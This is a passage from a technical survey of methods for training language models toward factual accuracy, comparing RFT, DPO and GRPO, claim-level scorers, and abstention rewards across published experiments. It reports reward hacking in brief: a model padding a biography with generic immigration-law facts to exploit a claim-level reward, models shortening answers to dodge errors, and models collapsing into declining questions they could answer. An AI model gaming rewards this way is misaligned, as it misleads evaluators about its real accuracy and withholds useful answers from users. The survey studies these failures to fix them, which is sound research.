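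Training may therefore have improved direct recall more than reasoning. Yang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can improve direct recall even when the model isn't allowed to reason. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the two explanations overlap, since a model that answers quickly may have correctly detected that it doesn't need to reason further. Testing the trained model with its reasoning switched off would help show how much recall contributed. If its score rose from 45.2% by about as much as the score with reasoning did, better direct recall could explain most of the gain.

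Another approach is to train one model to recall facts and use a second to answer the question. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short statements linking two things, such as a film and its director. The second model then read these statements and answered the question, and its answer determined the first model's reward. Because the second model was frozen, any improvement had to come from the statements.

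Most of their experiments also supplied retrieved facts, but one closed-book test used questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require several facts. Accuracy was 24.2% with statements from the untrained model and 30.0% with statements from the trained one. Training can therefore improve what a model writes before the answer, but the gain may not have come from related facts, because a statement could contain the answer itself. Removing such statements, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would make the test more informative.

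### What gave reinforcement learning its lead

Static RFT, which trains on correct reasoning from the starting model, achieved 37% of the gain from reinforcement learning on extracted TriviaQA answers, 19% on Natural Questions and 24% on HotpotQA.

Ma and Hewitt designed static RFT to show the effect of removing on-policy sampling. But it also removed the wrong answers, so either change could explain the difference from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also gave wordy answers half credit, while static RFT treated them as fully correct. Finally, static RFT made nearly five passes over the same 40,000 responses, while reinforcement learning kept generating new ones.

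Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of fresh samples and contrast separately, and their results suggest that fresh samples mattered more. Iterated RFT on GPT-OSS-20B, with half weight for wordy answers, would test whether this also holds when the model reasons before answering.

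## DPO on long factual answers

DPO barely changed the accuracy of short answers in Yang and colleagues' comparison. It has improved accuracy more on long answers, such as biographies and explanations of medical conditions. If a model writes ten biographies of the same person, some will be more accurate than others, so almost every prompt gives DPO a better and a worse answer to compare, both written by the model. Ten answers to a short question may all be equally wrong, which leaves DPO no such pair.

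Training on such pairs has reduced errors in several experiments. It's less clear whether the trained models also state more correct facts, or how close DPO comes to reinforcement learning.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so researchers score it by the share of its claims that are correct. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) scored answers with FActScore. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a smaller model checks each one against a Wikipedia article. The score is the fraction of claims that the article supports. VeriScore, a later scorer, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them using Google Search.

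Tian and colleagues also tried a scorer that needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and has a model answer it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so if 16 are "cello", it scores 0.8. This score measures how sure the model is about the topic, so a claim that he plays the flute would also score 0.8.

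The preference pairs came from sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing each answer with every other. The answer with the higher score became the preferred one. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.

Claim-level scoring is slow. According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scoring with the steps run one after another took 198 seconds and 52 searches with FActScore, and 235 seconds and 33 searches with VeriScore. This is much less of a problem for DPO, which needs the scores only once, before training, than for reinforcement learning, which has to score new answers throughout.

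### Biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-1 and Llama-2, on biographies of 296 people and questions about 150 medical conditions. They tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong.

| Method | Llama-1, biographies | Llama-1, medical | Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2, medical |
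|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.2% | 37.0% | 29.9% | 36.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 33.1% | 36.7% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| DoLa | 24.6% | 42.4% | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | | | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| DPO, model-confidence score | 21.7% | 35.8% | 15.4% | 29.6% |
| DPO, FActScore | 18.8% | 29.3% | 10.5% | 21.7% |

DPO with FActScore had the lowest error rate in all four columns. Inference-time intervention and DoLa change how the SFT model generates text, without further fine-tuning. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's version of Llama 2 trained on human preferences.

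The SFT baseline is weak, however. It was trained on all the sampled answers, including the inaccurate ones, so the model mainly learned the format. SFT on only the most accurate answers would have been a fairer comparison.

FActScore both ranked the training answers and scored the test answers, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Tian and colleagues checked this by having people grade the Llama-1 answers, which showed that most of the improvement was real. By the graders' count, DPO raised the share of correct claims from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions.

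The sampled answers all came from Llama-1, so Llama-1 trained on its own output and Llama-2 trained on its predecessor's. Llama-2 still improved a lot, perhaps because the two models are similar and Llama-2 had first undergone SFT on the same answers. When Tian and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-2-Chat, the error rate fell by less, from 25.2% to 16.9% on biographies and from 36.4% to 31.8% on medical questions.

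### Whose answers to prefer

In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), DPO made Llama-2 7B much worse on biographies when the preferred answers came from a model that looked up facts as it wrote. Looking up facts had been an obvious way to try to make those answers accurate.

| Llama-2 7B | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.9% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
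| No fine-tuning, with retrieval | 44.6% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 62.1% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with retrieval | 64.3% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by FActScore | 58.4% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with retrieval | 76.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval made the preferred answers more accurate, but it also added many facts the model may not have known. DPO then taught the model to write equally detailed answers without retrieval. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect when they used SFT to teach models new facts.

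Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a modified form of DPO. Before training, 49% of the model's sentences were correct. Training on pairs of its own answers raised this to 78%, and training on pairs from another model, InternLM2-7B, raised it to 59%. When the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document, training on those pairs lowered the figure to 39%.

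SFT shows a related effect. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, fine-tuned three models on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They compared training on Wikipedia text with training on the models' own answers, after removing either claims that Wikipedia didn't support or claims that a probe of the model's internal state classified as false. To keep length from affecting the comparison, they cut the training texts to the same number of claims.

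For Mistral-7B on biographies, the share of correct claims was 30% before training and 55% after training on Wikipedia text. Training on the model's own answers raised it to 70% when they were selected by the Wikipedia filter and 77% when they were selected by the probe. The probe also usually did better than the filter across models and subjects, although the texts it selected contained more errors. Newman and colleagues think unfamiliar facts in the training data do more harm than false ones.

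This may also be why DPO did so poorly on short questions for Yang and colleagues, whose preferred answers came from the dataset.

### Ordinary preferences can add errors

Developers often use DPO to make a model more helpful in general. Lin and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by training Llama-2 70B on two kinds of pairs of its own answers. One kind ranked answers by how well they followed the instruction, and the other by the share of correct claims. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained with SFT and ordinary DPO.

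| Llama-2 70B | Wrong claims, biographies | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 55.3% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| The same, then DPO on instruction-following pairs | 57.7% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| The same SFT, then DPO on factual pairs | 52.9% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 50.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| The same, then DPO on both kinds of pairs | 52.1% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

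Ordinary preference data favoured long, detailed answers, which contained more correct claims but even more false ones. Training with DPO on factual preference pairs alone reduced errors, but the judge rated the answers lower.

Factuality-aware SFT trained on human answers for most instructions and on the pre-trained model's own answers for those that asked for facts. Of the five, it produced the most accurate biographies. Adding DPO made the biographies slightly less accurate but more detailed, and it lowered the error rate on two other sets of factual prompts by 5 to 7 points.

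Using one set of pairs for both goals can therefore train a model toward the wrong behavior. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tries to correct this by adding a factuality label to each answer in a preference dataset.

### DPO compared with reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2025 compared DPO with GRPO on long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. To make VeriScore fast enough for GRPO, they ran many of its steps in parallel, which cut the time to score an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

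For DPO, ten answers were sampled per prompt, and the two with the largest difference in score were paired, as long as their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without this limit, the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one, and DPO trains the model to write much shorter answers.

The GRPO reward was F/(T + 1), plus 0.1 if the untrained model judged the answer better than its own. The "+1" prevents division by zero and also discourages very short answers, because one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while 20 out of 20 score 0.95. The table shows averages over six sets of prompts. Here the win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% means no change in quality.

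| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO, accuracy reward only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO, full reward | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO nearly matched GRPO on accuracy, but its answers had a much lower win rate with the judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute GRPO's better quality to both fresh samples and the full reward. The fairest comparison is with the accuracy-only version of GRPO, because DPO's pairs were also chosen without considering quality. That version's win rate was below 50% too, so leaving quality out probably caused much of DPO's loss of quality. Accuracy-only GRPO still beat DPO by 1.9 points on accuracy and 5.7 on win rate.

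A model trained with GRPO can also exploit a claim-level reward. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasons before answering. Their main method was GRPO with a binary reward. An answer received a reward of 1 if a larger model found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They also tried GRPO with two other rewards, VeriScore and a general quality score from an LLM judge.

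SFT was trained on the most accurate of eight sampled answers. DPO was trained on the pair with the largest accuracy gap and a length difference below 10%. For long answers, the hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims that were wrong. AlpacaEval measures the quality of chat responses.

| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, long | Hallucination rate, short | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
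|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, LLM-judge reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 8.5 points on long answers and 3.4 on short ones, compared with 1.0 and 0.4 for SFT. GRPO with the binary reward lowered it by 24.4 points on long answers and 33.0 on short ones. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, DPO lowered the rate by 7.5 points on long answers and hardly at all on short ones.

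These comparisons differ in both training method and score, because SFT and DPO used VeriScore to rank answers and the main method did not. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain that the binary score often gave all eight answers to a prompt the same value, so it could not be used to rank them. GRPO with VeriScore is a closer comparison, and it improved by 21.3 and 18.3 points. Reinforcement learning did much better than DPO even with the same kind of score.

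It also did more damage to other abilities. With VeriScore as the reward, its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 for DPO. DPO made a smaller improvement, but its average over the ten tests, which include mathematics and coding, fell by only 0.4.

The two studies' results differ less for DPO than for reinforcement learning. Compared with the starting model, DPO improved accuracy by 11.9 points in the first study and 8.5 in the second, while GRPO with an accuracy-based reward improved it by 13.8 and 21.3. The models, prompts and length of training all differed, so the cause of GRPO's larger gain in the second study is unclear. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) tested a newer method for long answers, using the VeriScore and binary rewards from these two studies as baselines.

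### Stale pairs and errors in preferred answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller gains to its fixed data. Suppose a preferred biography has six correct claims out of ten and the rejected one has three. Training on this pair helps at first, but once the model usually gets seven claims right, it still pushes the model towards an answer with four errors. By then, GRPO would be comparing newer, better answers. Repeated rounds of DPO can also refresh the pairs.

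Errors in the preferred answer are a problem even when the pairs are fresh. DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including its false sentences, and lowers that of the whole rejected answer, including its true ones. In Gu and colleagues' method, Mask-DPO, another model labels each sentence as true or false, and the margin includes only the true sentences from the preferred answer and the false sentences from the rejected one.

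On 177 test questions about new topics, ordinary DPO raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 68.4%, and Mask-DPO raised it to 77.5%. The model that scored this test had also labelled the training sentences. The gains were much smaller on FActScore, which had no part in the training. Scores there rose from 19.4% to 23.4% with ordinary DPO and to 25.6% with Mask-DPO.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

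DPO's objective can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen even with one-word answers.

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because other spellings such as "yes" gained probability. But training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained probability.

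This can't happen if the trainer adjusts each answer's logit separately, as in the Boardwalk example. But a real model computes all its logits from a shared internal state. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and an answer's logit is the dot product of the state with the answer's own vector. The model can describe the first Oasis concert with the right year, with the wrong year, or without a year. The numbers in this example are invented.

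| Answer | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Wrong year (rejected) | (2, 0) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| No year | (0, 3) | 0.25 | 0.77 |

If training changes only the state, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one, which is (0, 1) because the 2s cancel. A step of (0, 1) raises the logit of the preferred answer by 1, leaves the rejected one unchanged and raises the vague answer by 3. The margin m is now ln(0.19/0.45) − ln(0.05/0.30), which is 1 when computed from the unrounded probabilities. DPO has increased the margin, as it is designed to do, but the model is now less than half as likely to give the right year.

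Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, displacement is worse when the preferred and rejected answers have similar vectors and when the vectors of other likely answers point in the direction of the difference between those two. For longer answers, similarity between the model's internal states also matters. They used this similarity to score each pair, and the score correctly predicted which sets of pairs would lower the preferred answers' probability most.

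In one experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests instead lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74% to 33%. The training pairs were the model's own responses, and in over 70% of them both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

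In the three-answer example, SFT on the right year would move the state in the direction (0.5, −0.2), away from the vague answer. Adding this to DPO's direction (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.8), and the probability of the preferred answer then rises at first.

Factual pairs may be especially prone to displacement, because two biographies by the same model often share many sentences. Razin and colleagues also found that the rejected answer was often the longer one in the most troublesome pairs, and ranking by accuracy tends to produce such pairs. Pairing answers of similar length may therefore help in two ways. Their experiments didn't measure factual accuracy, though, and they note that displacement is probably often harmless in general chat training. Displacement could have contributed to DPO's low win rate in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' study, but a simpler explanation is that the pairs were ranked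 by accuracy alone.

### Fewer errors or more correct facts

A model can lower its error rate by leaving out claims it is unsure about. An answer with 10 correct claims and 10 errors is 50% accurate. Removing eight of the errors and four of the correct claims raises this to 75%, but the reader learns fewer facts. The table shows the two effects separately. The counts are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different scorers.

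| Training and test | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, DPO with FActScore, Llama-2 biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| The same, medical questions | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Tian and colleagues, DPO with model confidence, Llama-2 biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, DPO on factual pairs, 70B biographies | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
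| Gu and colleagues, Mask-DPO, biographies | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, GRPO with binary reward, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |

Errors fell in every row, but correct claims rose clearly only for Llama-2 biographies with FActScore. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' DPO model stated 25.7 correct facts per answer, compared with 17.5 after SFT, but most of that increase made up for the drop caused by SFT, since the model stated 23.5 before SFT.

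SFT can shorten answers even more. Newman and colleagues' most accurate Mistral model wrote biographies with about 11 claims, down from 63, and the number of correct claims fell from roughly 19 to 8. The model also declined to write 29% of the biographies. When the researchers removed claims at random, accuracy still rose from 30% to 53%, so about half the improvement didn't depend on choosing true claims.

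The binary reward creates a similar incentive to give short answers. If each claim has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is free of errors 34% of the time, but one with 20 claims only 0.08%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a proof that the binary reward preserves the relative probabilities of error-free answers. But error-free answers are usually shorter than answers with errors, so the average answer can still shrink. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

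Even a rise in correct claims doesn't show that a model can recall more facts, because it may just be stating more of what it could already recall. Gu and colleagues argue that training did change the model's knowledge, since the best of several sampled answers also became more accurate. But leaving out doubtful claims could also make the best answer more accurate.

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a more direct test on Qwen3-8B, using short questions from PopQA. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training, 18.6% after DPO and 20.6% after GRPO with the binary reward. When it could decline to answer, DPO lowered the share of wrong answers from 71.2% to 65.2%. DPO therefore seems to have made the model more selective about what it states, without improving its recall.

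## Training when the model may say "I don't know"

A model writing a biography can leave out a claim it doubts, but a model unsure of a one-word answer can only avoid an error by abstaining. Training for accuracy alone discourages abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare such training to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, where a student does best by guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

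Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. The table compares the expected score for giving that guess with the score for abstaining.

| Score for correct / abstaining / wrong | Answering | Abstaining | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | p | 0 | Always |
| +1 / −1 / −1 | 2p − 1 | −1 | Always |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 2p − 1 | 0 | p above 50% |

If p is 30%, guessing has an expected reward of 0.3 under the first rule, where abstaining earns 0, and −0.4 under the second, where abstaining earns −1. Under the third, guessing also has an expected reward of −0.4, but abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain. More generally, if a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above (1 + a)/2.

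The same argument applies to benchmarks, because developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores. In a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer when testing it.

### TruthRL and its baselines

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used the third rule as a reward for GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages to search. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which, like HotpotQA, has questions that require several facts. They ran the comparison with and without retrieved documents. They prompted the models to reason first and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to judge the answers.

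The main baselines were:

- **SFT** on the reference answer to every question.
- **R-Tuning**, an earlier method that uses SFT to teach abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong.
- **RFT with abstentions**, which trains on the model's own reasoning. For most questions the training response was one that reached the correct answer. For questions with no correct sample, it was one that ended in "I don't know".
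- **GRPO with a binary reward**, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

R-Tuning counts a question as known if the model gets it right even once in 256 tries, and so trains the model to answer it.

### How GRPO treats an abstention

Under GRPO, an abstention's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. The table gives the advantages for three groups, each with five rollouts, two of them abstentions.

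| Other three rollouts | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | Binary | | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-level | | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| One correct, two wrong | Binary | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| | Three-level | +1.60 | +0.27 | −1.07 |
| Two correct, one wrong | Binary | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| | Three-level | +1.07 | −0.27 | −1.60 |

The binary reward never makes abstaining more likely. It has no effect if a group of sampled responses contains no correct answer, and makes abstaining less likely if the group contains one. In training, the reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero.

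The three-level reward encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in a group and discourages it in the reverse case. Wei, Yang and colleagues say that any group with a correct answer discourages abstention, but the middle rows of the table show an exception. Still, during training, abstentions became rarer in groups with a correct answer and more common in groups without one.

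### Accuracy and wrong answers together

The table gives Llama's results averaged over the four benchmarks. The model abstained on the questions that it got neither right nor wrong.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval | Abstained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
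| SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| RFT with abstentions | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 37.7% | 53.5% | 8.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without retrieval, the binary reward produced the most correct answers but raised the hallucination rate by 10 points. Some of the 4.6-point accuracy gain probably came from the model guessing on questions it used to decline.

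The three-level reward cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell by 1.1 points. Compared with the binary reward, it produced 5.7 points fewer correct answers and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. This makes it the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 13% as much harm as a correct answer does good. With retrieval, it produced 7.8 points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, which raises that threshold to 27%.

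On Qwen without retrieval, the three-level reward lowered correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6% and wrong ones from 61.4% to 12.9%.

The paper states that SFT raised accuracy, but in its results this happened only with retrieval. Without retrieval, accuracy fell by 7.3 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Training on unknown facts encourages guessing, which may be part of the reason. Another likely reason is that SFT on answers alone taught the model to stop reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 16.3% after SFT but only to 79.5% after RFT, which kept the reasoning. With retrieval, the model can often find the answer in the documents, so the loss of reasoning may matter less.

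Without retrieval, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers but also greatly reduced correct ones. Llama trained this way also abstained far outside the training task, declining 91.3% of the GSM8K problems. After training with the three-level reward, it declined only 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right.

The three-level reward also taught the model when to abstain. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly, even with retrieval. Models trained with SFT or the binary reward answered nearly all of these questions incorrectly.

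### DPO, repeated DPO and online GRPO

Wei, Yang and colleagues also trained Llama with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, then ran four more rounds with new pairs built from the updated model. All these results are with retrieval. The truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Training | Truthfulness | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
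| Prompting only | −16.4 | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO | −10.1 | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −4.4 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −0.1 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 12.6 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.0 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| Online GRPO, three-level reward | 25.6 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Truthfulness rose through three rounds of new pairs, and GRPO, which samples continuously, did best. These results appear to be strong evidence for fresh samples, and Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that online training is better than the offline and semi-online versions.

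The first two data refreshes raised accuracy from 41.0% to 45.6%, after which it stopped rising. The round 3 DPO model and the GRPO model have practically the same accuracy. GRPO's 13-point lead in truthfulness comes entirely from abstaining on questions that the DPO model answered incorrectly.

The DPO pairs probably explain much of that difference. They trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only on questions with no correct sample. On all other questions, they trained it to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. If the model got a question right 10% of the time, no pair would train it to abstain, whereas GRPO's reward would usually favour abstaining. Questions with no correct sample are probably also rare when the model can read documents. R-Tuning, which uses the same kind of label, had an abstention rate of 46.6% without retrieval and 11.1% with it.

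The comparison has other confounds. Each round of DPO added another pass of training, so the later models had trained longer as well as on fresher pairs. DPO also used three times GRPO's learning rate and half its batch size. The collapse in round 4 is hard to interpret without repeated runs. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated offline training can't balance trying new answers against reinforcing known ones, but a learning rate that was too high for a fifth pass could also have caused the collapse.

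A fairer test would build DPO pairs from the three-level reward, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer on every question. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO with pairs refreshed every 100 updates could match GRPO in mathematics. This comparison doesn't show whether the same is true when the model may abstain.

### How much an abstention should earn

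Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining, again with retrieval, and tested the models on CRAG. With a reward of −0.5, the model answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 26.9% incorrectly. With a reward of 0, the figures were 56.6% and 19.4%, and with +0.5 they were 50.5% and 15.8%.

The paper recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the highest truthfulness score. That result is not surprising, since the score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2.

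Two smaller models responded much more strongly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B with GRPO on medical questions that had four options plus "I don't know". Before training, and without the "I don't know" option, Granite answered 46.8% correctly and Qwen 67.5%. The table gives the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses after training. With about 100 test questions, each figure could easily be off by several points.

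| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the expected values, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so does no worse on average than abstaining. The lower rows show a failure, since with a reward of 0.3 Granite should still have answered the questions it was more than 65% sure of, but it abstained on everything. Granite switched to abstaining on most questions once the break-even level rose above its average accuracy. Qwen, whose average accuracy stayed above that level throughout, never switched.

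A model must also sometimes abstain before reinforcement learning can encourage abstention. Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so its groups of sampled answers almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first used SFT on medical questions, with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of the mathematics problems correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. When they instead replaced the answers to questions that the model had got wrong, it answered 21% correctly and 34% wrongly. They attribute the worse result to the larger share of abstentions in that SFT data.

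### Collapse into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can come to decline questions it could answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, chosen so that answering every question would lose points on average.

They then tested the model on 500 held-out easy questions. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The model had therefore learned to abstain on the hard questions and applied this to the easy ones.

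The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. If a model answers with probability q, the reward's effect on the decision to answer and the penalty's pull towards the starting model are both proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand questions. A model that almost always abstains therefore learns almost nothing from either. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed equally fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

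Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided this collapse because its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. That is plausible with retrieval. Without retrieval, Llama trained with the binary reward answered every CRAG question and was wrong more often than right, yet Llama trained with the three-level reward still answered 55% of them. Questions that are too hard on average may therefore be necessary for a collapse but not sufficient.

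### Why the reward can act as a switch

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that changing the reward for abstaining gave little control over how cautious a model became. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on closed-book questions with five different rewards. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9 it abstained far more often, but raising the reward further to 0 made little difference. In theory, that last increase should have made the model more cautious, because it raised the chance of being right needed to justify answering from 5% to 50%.

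GRPO's division by the standard deviation can explain this. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages depend on how many there are of each, but not on the gap between their rewards. An abstention that earns −0.9 therefore gets the same advantage as one that earns 0. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups may have been more common in Jha and colleagues' experiments, which used eight rollouts and multiple-choice questions.

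Che and colleagues found that normalization can also cancel a severe penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs 4.5 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure. But in a group of five with four abstentions and one answer, normalization gives the answer an advantage of +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A model that rarely answers therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

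The best reward can also change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that give b for a safe response and r for a correct attempt, so attempting has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is above b/r. In seven settings, including grade-school mathematics with an "I don't know" option, no run that started with a chance of success above b/r ended with the model almost never attempting an answer. Some runs that started slightly below b/r also avoided this outcome, because the model became more accurate before it stopped trying. This suggests improving accuracy first and making the reward stricter later. That approach worked on a logic task, but they did not test it on factual questions.

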